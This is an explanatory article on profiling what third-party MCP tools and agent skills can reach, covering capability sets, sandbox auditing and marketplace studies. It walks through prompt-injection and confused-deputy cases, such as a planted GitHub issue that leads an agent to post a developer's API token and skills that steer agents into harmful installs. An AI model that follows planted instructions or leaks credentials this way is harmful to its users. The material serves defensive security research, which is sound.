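# Semantic capability profiling of third-party tools for LLM agents

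## Third-party tools and the access they receive

Semantic capability profiling describes what an AI agent's tool can reach, based on what the tool's author has declared about it. An LLM agent is an application in which a large language model (LLM) works towards a user's goal by choosing actions. A tool is a program that the agent can call by name, with arguments, and that returns its result to the model. Tools read files, query databases, drive browsers and send messages. Many come from people the user has never dealt with, and tools usually run with the user's own access to files and the network. A capability profile records what a tool can reach and the kind of evidence behind each entry, so that someone can review the tool before an agent uses it.

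Profiling a third-party tool is like vetting any other third-party software package, except that the model reads the tool's output as text, and that text can affect what the agent does next.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agent applications discover and call tools. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools over MCP. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

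An exchange starts when the application launches a server or contacts one that is already running. In protocol versions up to that of November 2025, the application then sent an `initialize` request, and the two sides agreed on a version and listed the protocol features they supported. The version of 28 July 2026 dropped this handshake. Each request now carries the version and the application's features with it, and an application that wants to know a server's features beforehand can send an optional `server/discover` request. Plenty of older servers still expect the handshake, so Model Context Protocol advises applications that support both styles to try `server/discover` first and fall back to `initialize`. (MCP's documents call these protocol features "capabilities". A server with the "tools" capability is simply a server that offers tools, and the word there has no bearing on which files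 or hosts they can reach.)

Next the application sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for this exchange, requires each definition to have a name and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. A definition normally also has a plain-language description. The tool's author may add annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, and an output schema. In the specification's example, the `get_weather` tool has a one-line description and one required argument, a location. The application gathers the definitions from all its servers into one registry and shows them to the model.

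As Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, the model only produces structured output that names a tool and its arguments. An interpreter, an ordinary deterministic program inside the application, makes the call. For the weather tool, the interpreter sends a `tools/call` request with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York", and the server returns a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions. The interpreter appends that text to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output, and runs the model again. This can repeat for several rounds before the model answers the user.

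Error messages reach the model in the same way. The specification recommends that applications pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. The model therefore receives whatever the tool's code puts in an error, such as a file path, part of a configuration file or the argument just passed to the tool.

MCP defines the format of the messages between application and server, but does not govern what the server's code does between receiving a call and answering it. When a tool opens a file or contacts a host, it does so through the operating system, and the MCP messages contain no record of this unless the server's code adds one.

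Whether a server is local or remote matters a good deal for review. A local server runs on the user's machine. The application usually starts it as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and answers over HTTP. Model Context Protocol gives as examples the local filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches and the remote server that the error-monitoring company Sentry hosts.

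A local server's code sits on the user's disk, where a reviewer can run it and usually inspect it. The server also has direct access to that machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that applications warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the application that launched them. A remote server cannot open a file on the user's laptop by itself. It receives the arguments the agent sends and any account access the user has authorised, which may include a mailbox or a company's source code. The reviewer generally cannot see the server's code, and the operator can change it at any time without the user installing anything.

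### Skills

Agents also take on third-party material in a looser form called a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills on two public marketplaces, describes how loading a skill turns the text of its `SKILL.md` document into instructions to the agent and its scripts into programs the agent can run.

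To install a skill, the user copies its folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The user approves nothing else, and the skill gets no separate account or process with limits of its own. It works inside the agent's existing session, with the shell (the program that executes typed commands), files, network connection and credentials that the agent already has. Pandey and colleagues therefore say that installation grants *authority*, meaning the standing to direct the agent persistently and without confirmation of each action, but adds no *privilege* that the session lacked before.

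Agent Skills, the specification for the skill format, defines `allowed-tools` as an optional header field listing tools that are "pre-approved to run", and marks it as experimental. The specification's example pre-approves commands for the version-control program git, commands for the data-processing program jq, and a tool for reading files. Pandey and colleagues point out that in at least one major agent, the field removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every unlisted tool callable. Someone used to phone permission screens would mistake the list for a limit on the skill. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could parse declared anything in the field.

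Third-party skills often receive considerable access. Of the study's 6,309 listings, half showed evidence that they could execute shell commands, 35% that they could read files and 13% that they could reach credentials, while only about 5% were judged to pose a threat. These percentages are estimates, since a language model assigned the capabilities by reading each skill's files. They also cover only part of two marketplaces, because the study deliberately excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones. Even so, the gap between the capability and threat figures is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it. Most skills with consequential capabilities show no sign of bad intent, so a search for malicious authors would miss them.

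### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is the access that a program has because it runs in the user's session, without anyone having granted it for the task. For example, a local weather tool needs to contact only one weather service, but if the application starts it in the ordinary way, without a sandbox, it can also read the user's documents and login keys for other machines. It can also read any environment variables the application passes to it. These are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to store API tokens, which let a program act on an online account. The tool's author may never have considered this access, but a bug, a compromised update or a cleverly chosen argument could exploit it.

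Applications can limit this access. The Model Context Protocol recommends that they launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let the user grant access to specific folders or the network when a server needs it. The protocol does not require this, so a reviewer cannot assume that a given application does it.

Even a benign tool can cause harm if an attacker controls how it is used. In computer security, a program with legitimate authority is called a confused deputy when someone without that authority induces the program to use it on their behalf. Agents are prone to this because instructions and data both reach the model as text. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and tries to pass it off as an instruction.

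Suppose a developer asks an agent to work through the open issues of a public code repository. One issue, filed by a stranger, reports a crash and asks whoever handles it to attach the output of a diagnostic tool. The agent has such a tool, which prints the settings of its own process, including an environment variable that holds the developer's API token. If the model follows the request, it calls the tool and receives the token as ordinary result text. If the agent then posts that text as a reply to the issue, the stranger gets the token, although nobody wrote malicious code and the tool did what its description says. Even if the agent posts nothing, the token is still in the model's context, and any later tool call could send it out.

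Ambient authority can cause a leak without an attacker. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, which becomes public when the agent copies the file with one tool and publishes the project with another. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Reviewing either tool alone would not have revealed a problem, because copying files and publishing code are the tools' intended functions.

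Writers on agent security use the term "confused deputy" in different ways. Tan (2026) applies it to otherwise benign tools that expose files or environment variables when given attacker-controlled input. Pandey and colleagues apply it to the agent, when a skill turns the agent's access against the user. MCP's security guidance uses it more narrowly, for an attack on servers that sit between an application and an outside service. The attacker exploits a consent the user gave earlier to obtain an authorisation code without the user's approval. This attack relies on a flaw in the login procedure and can occur without a language model misreading anything.

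### The description and the code

A user deciding whether to use a tool sees its name, its description and perhaps a prompt to approve a particular call. The model selects tools based on much the same information. Normally, neither the user nor the model reads the code that determines what the tool does.

Adam and colleagues illustrate the gap with a short tool called `write_file`, which is described only as writing given content to a file at a given path. Before writing the file, the code also sends the tool's name and the content's size to a metrics module. This hardly matters for an open-source project, but for a company's closed code it may disclose something private. Such a gap can arise without deceit, because tool descriptions, like other documentation, can be vague, out of date or wrong.

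A confirmation prompt does little about this. The specification recommends that applications show the arguments before sending them and keep a human in the loop who can refuse a call. A user who checks the path and content and then approves `write_file` has seen only what was on the screen, and the call still sends the metrics message. Adam and colleagues add that frequent prompts wear users down until they stop reading them. Annotations do not solve the problem either, because under the specification applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the reviewer is still trying to find out whether to trust the server.

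Reviewers can find out what a tool does by reading its code, but this is slow, and often impossible when the server is proprietary or remote. They therefore have to judge the tool from partial evidence and distinguish between what its author declares, what its code could do, what it has been recorded doing, and what the surrounding system lets it do.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "semantic capability profiling" comes from an auditing system that Tan and four co-authors built for MCP tools, though the first version had no such component. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), posted on 3 January, describes a prototype that runs untrusted tools inside a WebAssembly sandbox. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and the sandbox lets a program use only the files and other resources that the operator provides. The prototype then searches the tool's output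 for pieces of the environment values and file contents that the tool could access. The January abstract includes no step for inferring capabilities from a tool's declarations. Static analysis, the examination of code or text without running it, appears only as a simple string-matching baseline.

The current text of the paper calls the system SandScope. Tan's abstract for a conference talk on 6 October 2026 also uses this new name and describes a semantic layer, which recovers declared capabilities from `tools/list` responses and from the places in source code where a server registers its tools. The authors therefore added the layer between January and October 2026. According to Tan, the layer is meant to characterise what tools might reach when execution is incomplete, which is common. SandScope finished even a brief run for fewer than four in ten of the real repositories it tried.

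In SandScope, "semantic capability profiling" means labelling a tool's capabilities from the meaning of its declarations. The system assigns these labels without calling the tool, and records evidence from controlled runs separately. A filesystem access label means that the tool's name, description, schema or registration points to work with files, not that anyone observed the tool opening one. Security readers who know SandScope as a sandboxing tool could take the term to mean a list of capabilities found by running the tool, because in the study of programming languages, a program's semantics is what it does when it runs.

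## What "capability" means: declared, possible, observed and granted

In a profile, a capability is an action a tool can take on something outside its own code, such as reading a file or contacting a host. In *Measuring Least Privilege*, a post about analysing Rust programs, Harvey counts reading `/etc/passwd` and writing to `/tmp` as capabilities of a software package.

The word "capability" has other uses in the literature. In operating-system research, a capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the authority to use it (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, *Capability Myths Demolished*, 2003). A program that holds one can use the resource, whereas an entry in a profile only describes access. *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) uses the word for the callable tool itself.

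"This tool can use the network" can mean that the tool's author declared network use, that the code contains a network call nobody has seen run, that a monitor recorded a connection, or that the sandbox leaves the network open. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Four sets for one tool

Take one version of one tool, and let each capability be a pair of an action and a target, such as writing `notes.txt` or connecting to a particular host. Four sets of such pairs describe the tool:

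- D, the declared capabilities: what the tool's name, description, schema, annotations or manifest says it can do.
- P, the possible capabilities: what its code would attempt in at least one run, given some combination of arguments, files, settings and network replies.
- O, the observed capabilities: what a reviewer recorded the tool doing, or attempting, in the runs the reviewer made.
- G, the granted capabilities: what the surrounding system would let the tool do. Ambient authority belongs here.

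O lies within P, because an action that occurred in a run must be possible. This holds only if each action is attributed to the right program, which can be difficult. When Pandey and colleagues had an agent run skills in a sandbox, they added control runs for a small part of their sample. The agent used the shell and read environment variables in the controls for every skill. Because it does these things anyway, a record of them is not evidence about the skill.

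The observed set O can also be far smaller than the possible set P. A language model classified half of the skills in that study as able to execute shell commands, but the sandbox recorded shell use for only about one in twelve.

O includes a blocked attempt but not its intended effect. If a tool tries to open a connection and the sandbox refuses, the attempt is in O, and therefore in P, while the connection is outside G. O* is the set of attempts that succeeded, and ⊆ means "lies within". Then O* ⊆ O ⊆ P, and O* ⊆ G as long as the sandbox works. Pandey and colleagues ran their skills under a policy with no open network access, and three runs still produced outbound attempts that the researchers classed as exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. A profile should list these as attempts, since the policy left the data no open route out.

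D and P can differ in both directions, since a description can list things the code cannot do and omit things it does. Either set can also change after a review. An MCP server may alter its tool list mid-session, and Pelov points out that the definitions carry no version identifier or digest to tie an approval to the text in force when the agent makes a call. The code can change too. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, and 2,830 of those left at least one without a fixed version, so new code can enter them without any action by their developers.

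G and P can also differ in both directions. For an unsandboxed weather tool, reading the user's login keys is in G even if its code never reads them. Only actions in both sets, P ∩ G, can take effect. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission system for skills that stores the declared permissions, the scope of the current task and the granted permissions as three separate lists. The `allowed-tools` field in the ordinary skill format lacks this separation, because the skill author's declaration can also act as a grant.

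A reviewer can read D, set G by configuring a sandbox, and build up O by running the tool. For most programs nobody can list P in full, so reviewers estimate it with static analysis, which can include too much or miss things. Harvey's analyser cannot analyse the C library beneath a Rust program and relies on a table that maps Rust functions to capabilities. The table does not distinguish a system call that changes the machine's state from one that checks whether output is going to a terminal, so the estimate can include actions the program never takes. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error, a deliberately malicious test server that scored 0 in static analysis and 60.7 in a sandboxed run. Since O lies within P, behaviour that appears in a run but not in the static result means that the static estimate was incomplete, provided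 the behaviour was attributed correctly.

### The sets applied to `write_file`

The `write_file` tool, which has undisclosed usage metrics, shows how the sets differ. Adam and colleagues made it by adding the metrics to a file-writing tool from an existing MCP server, to imitate a data leak in the agent software OpenClaw.

Its description, and so D, covers writing given content to the file at a given path, with no limit on the path. To estimate P, the researchers used static analysis to trace the code to two standard-library functions, one that writes files and one that writes to a network connection. The path is passed as an argument, so P includes writing to any file. The analysis also reported that the `content` argument influences the network write. This is correct but coarse, because the analysis would report the same thing if the code sent the whole file instead of its size.

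Adam and colleagues give an example of a context-dependent policy for G. When the user wants to edit files, the tool may write inside the workspace folder. It may normally use the network, but not when the session involves sensitive data. Suppose a reviewer runs the tool once under the stricter version of this policy and asks it to save `notes.txt` in the workspace. The table shows which sets each of four actions belongs to.

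| Action | In D? | In P? | In O after this run? | In G without a sandbox? | In G under the strict policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write `notes.txt` in the workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes, completed | Yes | Yes |
| Write to `~/.bashrc` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Send usage metrics | No | Yes | Yes, blocked | Yes | No |
| Read the user's login keys | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The description does not disclose the metrics, so comparing D with either P or O would reveal them. The write in the second row is arguably more dangerous. `~/.bashrc` holds commands that the shell runs whenever it starts, so an attacker who can steer a write to it can run code on the user's machine. Comparing D with P would not reveal this risk, because the description already covers writing to any path.

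This tool also shows why the level of detail matters. If capabilities are described in broad classes, P contains "write files", and a policy engine has to accept or reject the whole class. When Adam and colleagues had their engine decide from static analysis alone, it rejected legitimate file writes along with harmful ones, because static analysis could not determine where a write would go. Adding a small sandbox around the write inside the tool's code let the system check the actual path when the tool was called. The researchers compared four setups in a small test of three scenarios, each with an intended and a harmful variant. Only the combination of static analysis and these sandboxes allowed every intended variant and blocked every harmful one.

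### Vulnerability, exposure and malice

A capability is not in itself a defect, and capability analysis of ordinary software packages is already separate from vulnerability scanning. Google's *Capslock* (2023), which reports the privileged operations reachable from a Go package and its dependencies, is meant to complement such scanning. After learning of a network-related vulnerability, for example, a developer can use the capability list to find the packages with network access.

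To call a capability a vulnerability, a reviewer needs to know what the tool should be able to do, and none of the four sets contains that. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for file access as B, the set of reads and writes that a tool's declared contract and deployment justify. Reach is the set of all reads and writes that an attacker could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. The tool is vulnerable when Reach is not contained in B, so two tools with the same Reach can get different verdicts. A general file tool that the user has authorised for any path is working as intended, while a tool meant for one code repository is vulnerable if it can read files outside that repository.

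The main example comes from Anthropic's Git MCP server. Its `git_add` tool, which marks files for the next commit, accepted a path outside the repository, and a later call that displays pending changes returned that file's contents. Any credentials in the file would have gone to the model as ordinary result text.

A mismatch between a tool's category and its capabilities is much weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues examined 4,806 servers and found 787 that had file access but belonged to categories other than file handling. They use such mismatches only for screening, because a server that gives an agent memory, for example, has good reason to store data on disk. They ran selected candidates and confirmed 150 vulnerable instances. Even these depend on an estimate of B. The researchers drafted that estimate with a language model from the launch settings, the schema and the description, then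 extended it to cover what the code needs to run.

Exposure is how much harm a tool's reach would allow, whatever its author intended, while malice concerns only the author's intent. Pandey and colleagues measured both separately on the same skills. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read each skill's files, and then an agent ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox.

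The researchers did not choose which skills to run by how suspicious they looked. They report that Liu and colleagues had earlier collected 98,380 skills and run only the 4,287 that static analysis had flagged as suspicious. That is a sensible way to find malware, but it can leave out harmless-looking skills with extensive reach.

Each skill received a threat score for evidence of malicious intent. Skills scoring 0.50 or more were labeled "suspicious", and those scoring 0.70 or more "malicious". A separate exposure score, from 0 to 10, reflected how far the skill's capabilities reached and whether features such as autonomy or memory amplified them. Seven in ten listings (4,431) had at least one elevated capability, such as shell execution or credential access. Only 338, or 5.4%, received a verdict other than benign.

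| Exposure level | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | All listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

Among listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 were benign and 315 were flagged, so about four in five carry no threat verdict. Capability and exposure also differ, since at least 1,250 listings had an elevated capability but an exposure score of zero. The most common pattern among listings with any threat signal, at about a third, was offensive security tooling published as a skill. Defenders also use such tooling, so a flagged listing is not necessarily covert malware.

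All of these figures come from a scanner built and run by Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors. The scanner reaches its verdicts by applying a threshold to model scores, and no third party has evaluated it. When the researchers scanned 89 listings again, 84% received the same verdict. Human review of the flagged skills was unfinished, so the number of false alarms among the 338 is unknown. Any false alarms would make the benign majority larger.

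Any threats mislabeled as benign would reduce the number of benign skills with high exposure. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no threats, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. But most benign skills have low exposure, so a random 140 would include only about 31 of the 1,306 benign skills at the top two exposure levels. Finding no threats in 31 skills is compatible with a miss rate of up to roughly 9% in that group, or about 120 skills. Even then, benign skills would outnumber hostile ones at those levels by more than two to one. The exposure levels have had no outside check and are the weaker part of the result.

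### Shells, tokens and combinations

Some tools fit these definitions less neatly, such as a shell tool, which runs whatever command it is given. Its code may be only a few lines long, but P contains almost anything a program on the machine could attempt, so what the tool can actually do is very nearly G. Listing file access, network access and other capabilities separately would be accurate but not much help to a reviewer, who learns more from the limits around the tool.

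The documentation for Deno, a program for running JavaScript under explicit permissions, likewise advises users to treat permission to run other programs as equivalent to allowing everything. It also warns about combining that permission with write access. A program that can run one approved executable and write to the folder containing it can replace the executable with different code.

The set of capabilities shrinks once the command is known. A call that runs `date` does very little, even though the shell tool can do almost anything. Before each shell command runs, Pan and colleagues have a small separate agent infer which lower-level capabilities the command and any scripts it refers to will need. The resulting set describes the call instead of the tool, but it relies on a model's inference.

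Some tools must read a secret to work. For local servers that communicate over standard input and output, Model Context Protocol recommends retrieving credentials from the environment. A local GitHub tool that follows this advice reads an access token whenever it logs in, so its profile will contain "credential access", just as the profile of a credential-stealing tool would. To distinguish the two, a useful entry also records where the token goes. Sending it to GitHub is part of logging in, while sending it to another host or returning it to the model is a leak.

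The token also affects what an agent can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub with a classic personal access token that has the broad `repo` scope. The agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 with write access, and can use them on every repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues would require only two read-only tools confined to that repository.

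Here GitHub sets much of G, and a local sandbox cannot easily narrow it. The prototype by Adam and colleagues filters network traffic by domain name, so it cannot let an agent read posts on a site without also letting the agent publish there. The correct grant for the tool also varies with the request. *SkillScope* (2026) likewise points out that the same action by a skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

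Combinations of tools are even harder to profile, because tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If one tool reads project files and another sends messages, their combined profile lists both actions but omits that the model can pass the first tool's result to the second as an argument. Data moved between tools in this way in the earlier case of the copied configuration file and the published project. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) argues that to show such a transfer took place, an evaluator has to connect the authorisation, the capabilities that ran, the data that moved and its destination.

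The same pairing can occur inside a single skill, where a reviewer can at least see it. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings with both credential access and outbound network access. In another count, 628 skills combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel. Data could leak through these skills, but the researchers did not observe this happening.

How often an agent follows such a route depends heavily on the model. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a route as the probability that the agent takes it multiplied by the probability that it then leads to harm. They tested 150 cases in a mock environment, each pairing a skill that finds a target, such as a device or an account permission, with a skill that can act on it. A trial counted only if the second skill changed the same target that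 the first had found.

The finding skill alone never caused harm, and the acting skill alone did so in 1.4% of trials. With both available and a neutrally worded task, the average harm rate across nine models was 33.6%, ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. A combination that is safe with one model may therefore need another review when the user switches models.

In a second experiment by Xie and colleagues, the first skill only supplied a favourable security review. Averaged over five models, agents went ahead with a harmful installation in 1.1% of trials without the review and 83.9% with it. A profile that covers only files, network and shell would omit this influence, because the skill acts entirely through text that the model reads. Pan and colleagues therefore designed SkillGuard to control what a skill may add to the model's context as well as what actions it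 may take.

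## Reading capabilities from what a tool declares

A tool's declarations are evidence that is easy to collect, because a reviewer doesn't have to call the tool. SandScope's semantic layer turns these declarations into capability labels. Its results show how much of an unfamiliar collection of tools a reviewer can survey with such labels, and how coarse the survey is.

### From metadata to labels

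SandScope looks for metadata in up to three places. It first starts the server, sends a `tools/list` request and records the names, descriptions and schemas in the reply. If the server does not start, SandScope searches the source code for where the server registers its tools. In the FastMCP framework, for example, a programmer registers a tool by putting a short marker called a decorator above a function. If this search finds no tools, SandScope uses the README file and other information about the repository as weak context, but does not count any tools from them.

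SandScope then gives each recovered tool zero or more of nine capability labels. It marks a tool as security-sensitive if any of its labels belongs to a class that can "read, write, transmit, or act on external authority".

SandScope assigns these labels without calling any tool, even when it has started the server. The labels are therefore the same kind of evidence whether SandScope found the tool on a running server or in source code.

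Tan and colleagues applied the layer to 100 MCP repositories, chosen by star count from GitHub search results, and recovered 1,127 tools from 71 of them.

| Where the metadata came from | Repositories | Tools | Tools with a description | Tools marked sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tools/list` reply from a running server | 35 | 539 | 539 | 418 |
| Registrations in source code | 36 | 588 | 377 | 468 |
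| README or repository information only | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No usable metadata | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,127 | 916 | 886 |

Reading source code doubled the number of repositories with a tool-level profile, but the metadata was less complete. SandScope found no description for 211 of the 588 tools it extracted from source code. At least 91 of those 211 must still have been labeled sensitive, because 468 of the 588 tools are marked sensitive and only 377 have descriptions. Those labels can only be based on a tool's name, schema or registration code. Some servers also generate tool definitions at runtime, so their source may not contain a complete definition.

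A `tools/list` reply is better evidence of what a server offers, but it may not list every tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list no longer varies between connections. It may still vary with the client's authorisation, so a server can leave out tools that the user's token does not permit. A reviewer who profiles a server with a read-only test token may never see the write tools that a colleague's token allows. The reply can also run to several pages, and a profiler that stops after the first will miss tools.

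Other researchers have relied much more heavily on README files. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of about 177,000 MCP tools, used a language model to extract the tools and their descriptions from README text. This is a reasonable way to survey a whole ecosystem, where a few outdated entries matter little. But a README is weak evidence for someone vetting one server, because it can list tools that the installed version does not offer.

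### The 886 "sensitive" tools

The labels were distributed as follows. A tool can have several, so the counts add up to more than 1,127.

| Label | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | 500 | 44% |
| Browser automation | 348 | 31% |
| Unknown or benign utility | 241 | 21% |
| Cloud or SaaS (online software) operation | 209 | 19% |
| Filesystem access | 204 | 18% |
| Code repository operation | 198 | 18% |
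| Database access | 196 | 17% |
| Credential or secret handling | 94 | 8% |
| Shell or process execution | 62 | 6% |

The paper's headline figure is that 886 of its 1,127 tools (78.6%) declare at least one security-sensitive capability. The remaining 241 are exactly the number labelled "unknown or benign utility", so every tool with a more specific label appears to count as security-sensitive. That would presumably include the `get_weather` tool, which has to contact a weather service, alongside a tool that runs shell commands.

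The remaining 241 tools may still be unsafe, because "unknown or benign utility" covers both a calculator and a tool whose description is too vague to classify, which should worry a reviewer more. The individual labels are more useful for deciding what to examine first. At most 156 tools, about 14%, have the shell or credential label, and that list is far easier to review than one of 886.

The error in these counts is unknown. Tan and colleagues do not explain whether keyword rules, a language model or some other method assigns the labels, and they report no comparison with human labels. They acknowledge that the classifier may miss capabilities, and they treat the labels as a description of attack surface and a guide to further testing, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

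Other projects have checked their labels, or at least the conclusions they drew from them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) used a language model to analyse the capabilities of 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers, and reported the model's accuracy after 71 hours of checking the results by hand. That averages about 21 seconds per tool, which is enough time to read a description but hardly enough to inspect an implementation.

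To find pairs of skills that become risky together, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, used fixed text patterns to assign eight capabilities to 1,520 skills. They stated that the resulting labels are not ground truth. The patterns flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs in which each skill had passed on its own. They then audited 200 cases, each a flagged pair matched with one type of risk, and estimated that only 18.2% of such cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). A count based on automatic labels can therefore be much higher than the number of real risks. The 18.2% does not measure the accuracy of the labels, because a case could fail the audit either when a pattern had misfired or when the context made the combination harmless.

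*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* reports that its analyser detected capabilities in 100% of 491 samples from a benchmark built on 45 real servers, but specifies that this rate applies when capability indicators are present. The rate therefore gives no assurance about a tool whose metadata contains none.

### Label vocabularies

Even accurate labels are limited by their vocabulary. SandScope's nine labels mix kinds of resource, such as databases, with kinds of work, such as browser automation. A tool that comments on GitHub issues could reasonably receive the network, cloud and code-repository labels for a single action. No label separates reading from writing, and none covers environment variables, although SandScope plants canaries in them when it runs tools. The diagnostic tool that printed a developer's API token might be labelled as credential handling or as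 a benign utility, depending on how its author described it.

Pandey and colleagues separate file reading from file writing and have a class for credentials. Their language model produced 70 labels as it read the skills, and the researchers then merged these into eleven groups. They caution that the counts for rare labels are only indicative. Because the model read each skill's scripts as well as its instructions, the groups also come closer to possible capabilities than SandScope's labels do. Skill authors cannot describe capabilities as fully, because the `allowed-tools` field cannot express access to credentials or environment variables.

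The difference between reading and writing is becoming more important. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's finding that tools that directly modify external environments rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, makes this difference the basis of one of its two taxonomies. The first taxonomy sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive, reason or act. The second sorts them by permission (read-only, constrained write or write) and by whether they work in a trusted or untrusted environment. An agent that researches questions on the open web is read-only in an untrusted environment, while one that operates a whole computer can also write there.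 The second taxonomy captures exposure to prompt injection, a risk that SandScope's labels leave out. But a reviewer cannot tell the environment from a tool's definition, because it depends on where someone deploys the tool.

The number of labels allowed per tool also affects the results. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) assigned each tool a single primary function and classed 6.1% of tools as file access, compared with 18% in SandScope's count. Both studies drew on 100 popular GitHub projects, but the projects and the labelling methods differed, so the gap cannot come entirely from the number of labels. Still, a single-label count misses tools that access files as part of another primary function. Huang and colleagues used even coarser labels in their first screening, sorting whole servers into twelve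 categories, which is why they found so many servers with file access outside the file category.

A more detailed vocabulary helps only with the distinctions it includes. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) defines 29 capabilities, seven of them for files. The file capabilities distinguish reading project files from reading the home folder or sensitive files, so the label gives some idea of the target. The four network capabilities are outbound HTTP, outbound sockets, inbound connections, and downloading something to execute it. They describe how a skill uses the network but not which hosts it contacts.

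A tool's description can hide access to private pages if it omits the destinations the tool can reach. Shi and colleagues describe the `webpage-to-markdown` tool in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages and other content to Markdown text. The tool takes a URL, and its description is "Convert a webpage to markdown". The vulnerable version checked only that the URL was not empty, so an attacker who influenced the argument could make the tool fetch private local pages, and the agent would receive their contents as an ordinary result. This is server-side request forgery. A later patch accepted only web addresses and rejected private network addresses, although a user pointed out that attackers could still get around the check.

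The label "network access" is correct for both the vulnerable and patched versions of `webpage-to-markdown`, and also for `get_weather`, which needs to reach only one weather service. A profile that also recorded who chooses the destination would separate the two tools. A labeller could often work this out from the schema, since `webpage-to-markdown` takes a URL as an argument and `get_weather` takes a city name or zip code. The schema would not distinguish the vulnerable version from the patched one, because the address check is in the server's code. To find that difference, a reviewer has to read the code or run the tool.

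### Annotations

MCP also lets tool authors attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. A post on the project's blog explains the hints and what an application should assume when one is missing (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes something, can it destroy as well as add? | Yes |
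| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool interact with an open-ended set of outside entities? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but they do not help a reviewer compare tools. Shi and colleagues found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. An application that follows the defaults must treat the rest as equally risky, whether they add two numbers or delete a database.

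Under the July 2026 MCP specification, applications should trust annotations only from trusted servers. This rule began as a compromise during the design of annotations, after Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it could not trust. In the official TypeScript software kit, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* adds that applications should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from untrusted servers.

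Each application decides which servers to trust. According to Model Context Protocol, most applications treat installation as the sign of trust. That does not help someone still deciding whether to install a server. A reviewer can more safely act on an unfavourable annotation than a favourable one, since a dishonest author has little reason to exaggerate a tool's dangers.

Even an honest annotation can give a false sense of safety. `readOnlyHint` covers changes to the environment, not the sensitivity of the data a tool reads. The diagnostic tool's developer could truthfully mark it as read-only and closed-world, although it returns an API token to the model. An application that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run it without asking the user.

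In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one called `secretHint`. GitHub and OpenAI were writing another together, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while using MCP in production. New hints could make declarations more informative, but the maintainers advise using network controls or a sandbox wherever a user needs a guarantee.

### How informative descriptions are

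Because annotations are so rare, most of the information about a tool is in its written description. Shi and colleagues connected to 100 popular servers, collected the metadata of their 1,856 tools and sorted the descriptions into four levels. About 65% gave only a basic statement of the tool's function, averaging fewer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words). Another 28% included operating constraints, such as what input the tool requires. Only 130, or 7%, included security information, such as access limits or warnings about misuse. One description was empty or meaningless.

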